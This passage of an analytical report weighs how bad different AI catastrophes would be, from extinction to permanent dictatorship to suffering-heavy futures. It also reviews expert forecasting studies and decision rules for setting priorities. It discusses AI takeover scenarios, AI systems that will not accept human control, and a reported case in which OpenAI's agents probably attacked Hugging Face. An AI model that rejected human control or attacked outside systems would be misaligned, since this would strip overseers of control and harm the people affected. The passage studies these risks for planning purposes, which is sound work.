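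Sandberg's *Global and existential risks* lists the losses from an existential catastrophe, including the remaining years of people now alive, all the future lives that won't happen, and human culture. Some philosophers count only people who will exist whatever anyone decides, so they would leave out the future lives. If extinction took 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion years. Adding the years a population of that size would have lived over the next million years makes the loss about 25,000 times larger. Extinction is terrible either way, but it is that much worse than other disasters that kill billions only if future lives count.

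On the narrower view, a permanent dictatorship may also be hardly worse than one that lasts a lifetime. A regime that reshaped society would change who met and had children, so few of the people born a century later would have existed without it. A strict version of the view doesn't count their oppression as a reason to prevent the regime. Many people find that hard to accept, and some who hold such views make an exception by treating the creation of a miserable person as bad, while still treating the creation of a happy one as neutral. With that exception, s-risks become very important again, but the happy future lives that extinction would prevent still don't count.

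Other views treat domination as a wrong in itself, even if the rulers are kind. On some accounts that Bales describes, being able to control others is enough to dominate them, so a benevolent AI system that kept everyone happy but let no one remove it would still dominate them. Adding up good and suffering would give that system a perfect score. An analyst could account for this kind of wrong by adding a penalty for domination to the regime's loss of 8. Any penalty above 2 units per century would make the regime worse than extinction.

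This result shows a problem with treating domination as just one more harm to minimize. A ruler who kills everyone leaves nobody to dominate, but has not respected their freedom. People who object to domination may mean that nobody should dominate others, rather than that there should be as little domination as possible. On the first view, the dictator and the killer both act wrongly, but this doesn't settle which future is worse.

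### Would a human or an AI ruler be worse?

How bad a takeover is can also depend on what the rulers want. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he presents this as a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers mostly reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful. He also argues that humans are more likely to want revenge or enjoy cruelty.

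But the comparison should be between the AI systems and humans that would seize power, and these are probably worse than average. Suppose 90 of 100 possible AI systems would create a future worth 8 and the other 10 would create one worth 0. Suppose also that 80 of 100 possible humans would create a future worth 6 and the other 20 would create one worth 3. The average future is worth 7.2 under the AI systems and 5.4 under the humans. But if only the worst of each group seize power, the future is worth 0 under an AI system and 3 under a human. Davidson accepts that this selection effect makes AI takeover look worse, because people know much less about what AI systems will value than about what humans value.

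He thinks the effect is limited because seizing power may depend more on an AI system's willingness to obey and cooperate than on its other values. Developers might give a system good aims but fail to make it accept human control. But he expects future systems to spend much more of their training on tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness. These systems could use most of the future for something people consider worthless.

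In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Part of the disagreement may be ethical. An AI ruler might waste the future without causing much suffering, which would resemble extinction in the table, while a human ruler might produce something like the oppressive regime. In that case, someone who measured the loss against the good future would prefer the human, and someone who counted only suffering would prefer the AI.

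### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

Ranking would be much simpler if almost every future were either very good or close to worthless. Analysts could put every existential catastrophe in the second group and try to make that group less likely. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, similarly recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

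MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok. In one of their examples, governments can form a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less good forever. If the future is worth 100 when all goes well, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, governments should still form it, because the rule takes no account of differences in value among futures that avoid catastrophe.

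The Forethought paper separates two ways in which an action can change the value of the future. *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and *K* is the future's expected value if people avoid it. The subscript *x* marks the action and *b* marks doing nothing. The total change is (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b). For the world government, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1 from preventing extinction. The second is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5 from making the surviving civilisation worse. Maxipok leaves out the second part, which is safe only if that part is always small.

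One defence is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in whatever comes near enough. They reply that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. People who became enormously rich might also run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on moral causes, but they might choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their favourite god.

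Another defence of the rule for preventing extinction is that goodness has an upper limit and a modest utopia would be close to it. Few people would risk a world of 100 billion free and happy people for a tiny chance of something even better. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If so, a small chance of enormous suffering could outweigh every possible good future. Human survival would then have negative expected value, which would undermine the rule.

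The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every future that misses it nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. They point out that if different groups divided up space, a future could have any fraction of the best possible value, depending on how much territory went to groups with good aims.

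A commenter on the forum summary of *Against Maxipok* objects that it attacks an unusually strong position that Bostrom probably never held. Bostrom did write that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. The commenter finds a weaker claim more plausible: most possible lock-ins that would move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 per cent as good. If that is right, a 5 per cent loss like the one in the world government example would be unusual, and grouping most bad lock-ins with extinction would be a reasonable approximation.

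Even if this weaker claim is true, two groups aren't enough to rank the worst outcomes. In the table, extinction scores 0 and the s-risk outcome −5, so both are less than 10 per cent as good as the good future. Someone who put them in the same group might accept the s-risk outcome to avoid extinction, and the loss relative to the good future would then be half as large again as the loss from extinction.

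### Ranking without settling the ethics

People who are unsure which ethical view is right could weight each view by their confidence in it. Someone with 70 per cent confidence in measuring the loss and 30 per cent in counting only suffering would score extinction at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the regime at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, and so would rank extinction as slightly worse.

This calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing in both views, which is doubtful. Another method rescales each view so that its best outcome scores 0 and its worst scores 1. With the same confidence in each view, extinction then scores 0.47 and the regime 0.52, which reverses their order. The Forethought paper describes several such methods and finds no consensus on which is right, or on whether these comparisons mean anything.

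Some methods also let the most extreme ethical view determine the whole ranking. If each view in a series implies stakes a hundred times higher than the last, the later views will outweigh the earlier ones, however strange they become, unless people are at least a hundred times less confident in each successive view.

Some outcomes can be ranked without weighing good against suffering. The s-risk outcome has less good and more suffering per century than the regime, so anyone who cares about either should rank it as worse, if both last equally long and affect people who count morally. Most people could also agree that a shorter dictatorship is better than a longer one of the same kind, and that keeping a way out is better than losing it. Extinction and the regime are harder to compare because the regime has both more good and more suffering.

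## How far can scenarios and their probabilities be trusted?

To decide which bad futures to address first, people also need some idea of how likely each one is. Experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of these differences reflect disagreement, but others arise because the experts answered different questions.

### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

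Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

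| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practice does not change | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show how widely the experts disagreed, or how far the average might be from the truth.

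The experts lowered all their estimates when they assumed mitigation, but still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. They expected mitigation to help less with power centralisation than with competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to release unsafe systems. One expert thought this was because the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to profit from it, and technical measures alone can do little to change that. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the mitigations, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

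These percentages shouldn't be added together, because the risks can overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two. With 18 risks that each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the catastrophes were independent, but 10 per cent if they always happened together. The study didn't ask the experts how the risks were related.

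### What counts as a catastrophe?

The study's harm scale covers ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, and "authoritarian lock-in", though these are not equally bad. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard a million deaths are at least a hundred times as bad as losing $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so a cyberattack as costly as Katrina could get the same rating as a permanent world dictatorship.

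Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The top level also has no upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone.

The 18 per cent for power centralisation therefore covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. The risk's full name includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", which might cause an enormous financial loss without any change of government. One expert could give a 15 per cent chance to such a loss, 2 per cent to mass deaths and 1 per cent to lock-in. Another could swap the figures for financial loss and lock-in. Both would put 18 per cent on catastrophe, although they have very different futures in mind.

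The format of the question may also have raised the estimates. When people have little information, they tend to spread probability evenly over the categories a questionnaire lists, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels, an even spread puts 20 per cent on catastrophe, close to the average for dangerous capabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because the averages differed between risks and some experts put nothing on the top level. For discrimination by AI, one expert gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. But a scale with a separate level for extinction might well have produced different totals.

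The people who answered may also have been more worried than most. Only 20 per cent of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because few other people could tell 24 technical risks apart, but they warn that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

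Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Much of the gap could come from the tournaments' definition of catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose standard, since estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as agreeing.

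### Why months of argument changed so little

Specialists and superforecasters failed to agree about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and 169 people took part, roughly half from each group. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then argued in mixed teams. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others improve theirs.

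The specialists still ended up with a median estimate of about a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that participants' failure to change their forecasts would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. People who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how much long-term risk other participants would see. These patterns fit the explanation, but they help less to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts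 either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of the short-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that occurred, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups had expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

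The superforecasters' mistakes are some reason to think that powerful AI will arrive sooner than they expected, but not evidence that it will kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants with better short-term records were no more or less worried about the long term, so those records don't show whom to believe about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports a smaller follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Again, neither group changed its estimate much. But when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, the estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group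 and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI could do great harm, rather than whether it ever could.

Experts may also disagree because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them.

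### Other estimates, and what they measure

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) lists individual researchers' guesses at the chance of doom from AI. Yann LeCun's is 0 per cent, Geoffrey Hinton's and Paul Christiano's are about 50, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is almost 100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 per cent in March 2026.

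The paper also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. The paper calls this the probability of extinction, but existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that humanity survives, such as permanent subordination. Someone who thinks permanent subordination is much more likely than extinction could accept Ord's number but reject it as a probability of extinction.

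The numbers for power concentration are even harder to compare. Caplan gave a lasting totalitarian world government a 5 per cent chance of emerging in the next thousand years. The Delphi experts gave power centralisation more than three times that probability within five years, but their study counted much milder outcomes as catastrophes, so they weren't necessarily much more pessimistic than Caplan.

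There is little evidence that any of these estimates are accurate. Convergence Analysis notes that the answers in a large survey of AI experts changed with the wording of the questions. It also cites an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, in which the forecasts did only slightly better than chance. Those questions were easier to check than a question about takeover, which has no similar past events from which to calculate a base rate.

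### How stories change people's estimates

A good story can make its ending seem more probable than it is. In one such story, a company trains an AI system with the wrong goals, puts it to work everywhere, fails to notice the problem, becomes unable to switch the system off, and loses control of it for good. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the ending is about 80 per cent likely.

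The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, since the break happens in every case where both do. But the invasion gave the second group a reason to expect the break, and their average estimate was 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the first group.

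Multiplying the steps can also give too low a probability. A company could lose control in other ways, and each would add to the total. A sceptic could also divide the same story into ten steps, give each an 80 per cent chance, and get 11 per cent without learning anything new.

In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the Persuasion Tournament, asked experts on Canada and Japan to estimate the chances of different political and economic futures for those countries. After thinking through how each future might come about, the experts raised their estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. This happened more to experts who drew on many ideas than to those who relied on one big theory, perhaps because the first group found it easier to imagine how each story could be true.

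For example, an analyst might start with a 70 per cent chance that people broadly keep control of AI, a 20 per cent chance of AI takeover and a 10 per cent chance that a small group takes power. After reading a vivid account of each outcome that contains no new evidence, the analyst changes these to 65, 40 and 30, which add up to 135 per cent. Dividing each number by 1.35 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of takeover is now about 30 per cent instead of 20.

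### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The same effect can be useful when people are too sure of one future. People usually give too narrow a range when asked for one that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer. In a 1993 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which he compared such ranges before and after people worked with scenarios, and found that the scenarios could widen them. He argued that scenarios use one bias to correct another, because a coherent story makes an unfamiliar future more believable and so weakens people's confidence in the future they had expected.

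A wider range may still be too narrow. If someone's "90 per cent" ranges contained the truth only half the time, and their errors followed a bell curve, making every range 50 per cent wider would raise the success rate to only about 69 per cent. Widening can also go too far, since a range that covers every possible outcome doesn't help anyone choose.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different bias in 2013, in an experiment with graduate students of management. People often choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, for example as 200 jobs lost out of 600 instead of 400 saved. Students who went through a full scenario-planning process showed less of this framing bias and made better decisions. But the students worked on a business case, and the results may not hold for a government deciding how to prevent a coup.

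Later field experiments with professionals gave more mixed results. In work published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport planners to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The planners did not become consistently more or less confident. They viewed an investment more favorably if it did well in the scenario they had just considered, and less favorably if it did badly. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

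Flexibility is often sensible under deep uncertainty, so this is some support for using several scenarios and a warning about using only one. Officials who read only a story about AI takeover may come to favour whatever would have helped in that story, such as putting all advanced AI under one government, even if it would make a dictatorship easier to establish. None of these experiments tested whether scenarios help prevent a rare catastrophe, which would be very hard to test.

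### When governments prepared for the wrong futures

Official scenario sets have failed in ways that better probabilities might not have fixed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an American and a British example.

In the years after the attacks of September 2001, US officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios and used them to work out what the country needed to be able to do in an emergency. Twelve concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of needs was weighted towards responding to attacks. The other three covered an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Including a danger didn't ensure that the government was ready for it, as its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed.

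Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. In one sense this ranking was right, because a pandemic did come, but the planners had considered too few kinds of pandemic. They did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread as widely as they spread COVID-19. A plan that relies on finding and isolating sick people works much less well if many of those who infect others feel healthy.

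AI planners could make the same mistake by writing a dozen scenarios about loss of control that all assume somebody notices within hours. OpenAI took much longer to find out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a plan for switching off a dangerous system doesn't help much during such a delay.

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated yearly chance below one in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues object that these limits exclude the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI might create. The likelihood limit keeps the list manageable, but officials who apply it have to trust estimates that experts disagree on.

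### What can planners do about it?

Combining many people's forecasts is a fairly well-tested precaution. In the Persuasion Tournament, median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation, but they didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Analysts should therefore compare their forecasts with such a rule wherever there is a trend to extend, which there is for computing power but not for AI takeover.

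Tetlock's experiments support asking people for probabilities before they read the scenarios and again afterwards. Anyone whose estimate has risen can then explain which fact or argument changed their mind. If the futures are mutually exclusive, the list should include "something else", and the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. Having separate underwriters set the odds, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, would add another check.

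Narrower questions could avoid the trouble with the Delphi scale. Experts could give separate probabilities for a million deaths, for human extinction, and for a world government that nobody can remove for a century. These probabilities would still be guesses, but readers would know which outcome each one referred to.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that planners choose scenarios by committing to a few parameters in advance, such as whether someone intends the harm, and writing a scenario for every combination of parameter values. Three parameters with two values each give eight scenarios for each of four dangers: power concentration, loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. This method would have exposed the narrowness of a list made up almost entirely of terrorist attacks, and it makes planners consider several versions of each danger.

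In a pilot of the method, versions of the same danger differed in what they required of a government about as much as the four dangers differed from each other. This fits the British experience with influenza, but it is weak evidence because the team did the ratings itself and rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice. In 2026, British officials for the first time had a red team, a group whose job is to find weaknesses, challenge their assessment of the country's emergency capabilities.

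People who disagree about AI can also look for events in the next few years that would change their minds. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up tried this, and they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. Governments and developers will probably have to decide what to do long before the experts agree.

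## Which decision rule should turn scenarios into priorities?

People who have to act before the experts agree need a rule for turning a set of scenarios into a choice. Sensible rules can disagree even when everyone accepts the same figures. Suppose a government can afford only one of three safety strategies, and its analysts estimate how much harm would still occur under each of them in three bad futures:

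| Strategy | AI takeover | Power seizure | S-risk outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 90 | 200 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 190 |
| Z | 100 | 90 | 150 |
| *Probability* | 20% | 10% | 1% |

X does best against takeover, Y against a power seizure and Z against the s-risk outcome. At most one of these futures happens, and if none does, there is no loss.

### Four rules and three answers

The expected loss of strategy *a* is Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s* and *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from *a* in that scenario. The rule is to choose the strategy with the smallest expected loss. X has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.01 × 200 = 15. The totals for Y and Z are 16.9 and 30.5, so X is the choice. The argument for this rule is that it uses every number in the table and gives likelier scenarios more weight. If the probabilities are accurate, someone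 who made many such choices this way could expect less total harm than under any other rule.

The probabilities may not be accurate, though. If takeover had a 13 per cent chance instead of 20, X would score 13.6 and Y 13.4, so the choice would switch to Y. Experts' estimates differ by far more than that. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would consider acting on it. The philosopher John Broome disagrees, at least about climate change. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote his advice to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". They reply that a policy that looks best on one guess could be catastrophic on other guesses that fit the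 evidence equally well.

Maximin needs no probabilities. It chooses the strategy whose largest loss, max *L*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios, is smallest. The largest losses are 200 for X, 190 for Y and 150 for Z, so it chooses Z. This protects people as well as possible if the worst happens, but the rule ignores everything else. If Z's loss in the s-risk outcome were 189, just one unit less than Y's, maximin would still choose Z, although Z loses 50 units more than Y in a takeover and 40 more in a power seizure. It would also choose Z if the s-risk outcome had one chance in a billion.

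Minimax regret compares each strategy with the best one available in the same scenario. The regret of strategy *a* in scenario *s* is *R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min *L*(*b*, *s*), where the minimum is over all available strategies *b*. The rule selects the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Y.

| Strategy | AI takeover | Power seizure | S-risk outcome | Largest regret |
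|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Y | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Regret leaves out harm that no available strategy could have prevented. Lempert and colleagues like it because leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which strategy the rule picks. Suppose someone proposes a strategy W that loses 300 in each of the two likelier futures but only 100 in the s-risk outcome, where the best available loss was previously 150. The largest regrets of X, Y and Z become 100, 90 and 80, and the rule switches from Y to Z.

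Robust satisficing means choosing a strategy that is good enough in as many futures as possible. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes it as an alternative to maximising expected value when people know too little about the odds. In the simplest version, decision-makers set a limit *T* on acceptable loss and choose the strategy for which *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *T* in the most scenarios. With a limit of 60, Y is acceptable in a takeover and a power seizure, X only in a takeover, and Z in neither, so they would choose Y. One extreme scenario can't determine the choice by itself. But they would choose X with a limit of 40 and Z with a limit of 160, so the choice of limit may determine the strategy.

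### Should a tiny chance of enormous harm decide?

X has the lowest expected loss even though it does worst in the s-risk outcome, because that outcome has only a 1 per cent chance. Someone who gives more weight to suffering might say that 200 units is far too low. If the harms in the third column are multiplied by *k*, the expected losses are 13 + 2*k* for X, 15 + 1.9*k* for Y and 29 + 1.5*k* for Z. X is then best for *k* below 20, Y between 20 and 35, and Z above 35.

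With a large enough *k*, expected loss therefore gives the same answer as maximin. Raising the probability of the s-risk outcome has the same effect as raising its harm, provided the other two probabilities stay the same. The value of *k* could also partly reflect an attitude to risk. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. People may be unable to assign sharp probabilities and so assume unfavourable ones, or they may think worse outcomes deserve extra attention in any case.

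A single star might support 10¹⁶ miserable minds, about a million times the number of people alive today. If harm grows in proportion to the number of victims, *k* could be a million or more. Minimising expected loss would then mean choosing Z even if the s-risk outcome had a probability of one in a million. Takeover and power seizure, with a combined probability of 30 per cent, would hardly affect the decision.

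Some people accept this result. A harm that is a million times as large as another and a millionth as likely has the same expected loss, and it isn't obvious why a planner should at some point stop multiplying size by probability. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein accepts that an outcome can be highly improbable and still bad enough for ordinary cost–benefit analysis to recommend eliminating it.

But nobody can estimate the probability that such a calculation depends on. Evidence that can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion leaves the expected loss uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Tiny chances of enormous benefit also count. Sunstein calls these "miracles" and describes them as a possible mirror image of the worst cases. A planner who rejected a technology because of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would also have to consider a one-in-a-million chance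 that the technology would prevent an equally bad one. The two might roughly cancel out, or either might be a thousand times larger than the other.

A planner could instead ignore far-fetched dangers. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats before the science is certain, all agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability. The effect of a fixed cut-off also depends on how analysts divide up the futures. If they ignore everything below one in 10,000, they will keep a danger with a one in 1,000 chance, but if they split it into 20 equally likely versions, each will have a one in 20,000 chance and they will ignore them all.

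### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Gardiner (2004), in an article on the ethics of climate change, defends maximin for a limited set of cases, in which people have no reliable information about the probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they could not accept. He takes these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Sunstein quotes an example from a later paper by Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, while option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has a good reason to choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

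Gardiner thinks climate change arguably meets these conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 per cent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that such a loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner's later paper, denies that one principle can capture people's intuitions about such cases and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better.

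AI probably meets the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but it is much less clear that it meets the condition that people should care little about the gains. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. The example with X, Y and Z fails this condition too, because a government that chose Z over X would suffer 80 more units of harm in a takeover, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening.

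Sunstein also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still very bad dangers, some of them 90 per cent likely. Under maximin, the society should remove the possible catastrophes, but removing even one might leave no money for the dangers that are almost certain. Much of the world's risk policy involves this kind of choice, since governments have to pay for hospitals and flood defences as well as AI safety.

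Sunstein rejects one popular objection, that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Critics give the example of someone who refuses a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. That would be foolish, but the example assumes exact probabilities, whereas Sunstein defends maximin for Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He thinks this is rare in its pure form. Regulators can often say at least that a probability lies between, for instance, 1 and 5 per cent.

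In 2020, Sunstein called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, even if some of the measures turn out to be unnecessary. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would give up to avoid it. If one option could bring anything from −5 to 10 and another anything from −6 to 15, maximin requires choosing the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. If that difference hardly matters, the chance of an extra five units is a good reason to choose the second.

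Planners can also combine the rules. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, when choosing a principle for distributing income, preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum. A government could choose the strategy with the lowest expected loss among those whose worst loss stays under a limit. With a limit of 195, it would rule out X and choose Y, while a limit of 160 would leave only Z. This protects against extreme losses without requiring anyone to estimate a tiny probability, but someone still has to justify the limit.

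### Is "good enough" a good enough standard?

Researchers who study deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, usually measuring success by regret. Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule makes sense for policies that could affect people for hundreds or thousands of years.

Critics worry that choosing the strategy that succeeds in the most futures depends on hidden probabilities, because the planner has to decide how much each future counts. Counting every scenario once gives the s-risk outcome in the table as much weight as a takeover, which is 20 times as likely. This amounts to treating the scenarios as equally probable, although the rule's supporters adopted it because they distrusted judgements of probability.

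Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial answer, which is to count sets of probabilities instead of scenarios. One set might give takeover a 20 per cent chance and power seizure 10 per cent, while another reverses these figures. The planner would collect all the sets that fit the evidence and count those under which a strategy's expected loss is acceptable. If the evidence is too vague for any one set to be correct, the count isn't a probability, because there is no true set to estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct set exists.

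They also ask why planners should look for strategies that are good enough, rather than best, in many cases, and they answer by treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40 prefer the tax alone. Someone then splits the combined policy into a generous version and a modest one, and each gets 30 votes. The tax alone now wins with 40, although no voter has changed their mind about it. This can't happen if voters approve every policy they find acceptable, since most who approve one version of the combined policy will also approve the other. Any safety strategy can similarly be split into dozens of versions, so a rule sensitive to such splits would be easy to manipulate.

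The argument works only if what counts as acceptable doesn't depend on the other options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret as the measure and recommend a fixed limit, under which adding strategy W could not make Y less acceptable. They add that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. In the table, Z has no regret in the s-risk outcome, even though 150 units of harm occur.

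A fixed limit has a serious drawback for studying the worst outcomes, because it ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit. With a limit of 60, all three strategies fail in the s-risk outcome. The rule therefore treats Z as no better than X in that outcome, even though Z prevents 50 more units of harm, and it would do the same if the difference were 50 million. Planners could add a second, much higher limit for disasters, or use robust satisficing only to draw up a shortlist.

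Mogensen and Thorstad present their conclusions as the start of a discussion. Voting theory offers other methods that might be even better. Researchers also developed the tools for robust satisficing only recently, so there is no record of how well it works over centuries.

### A trial with government capabilities

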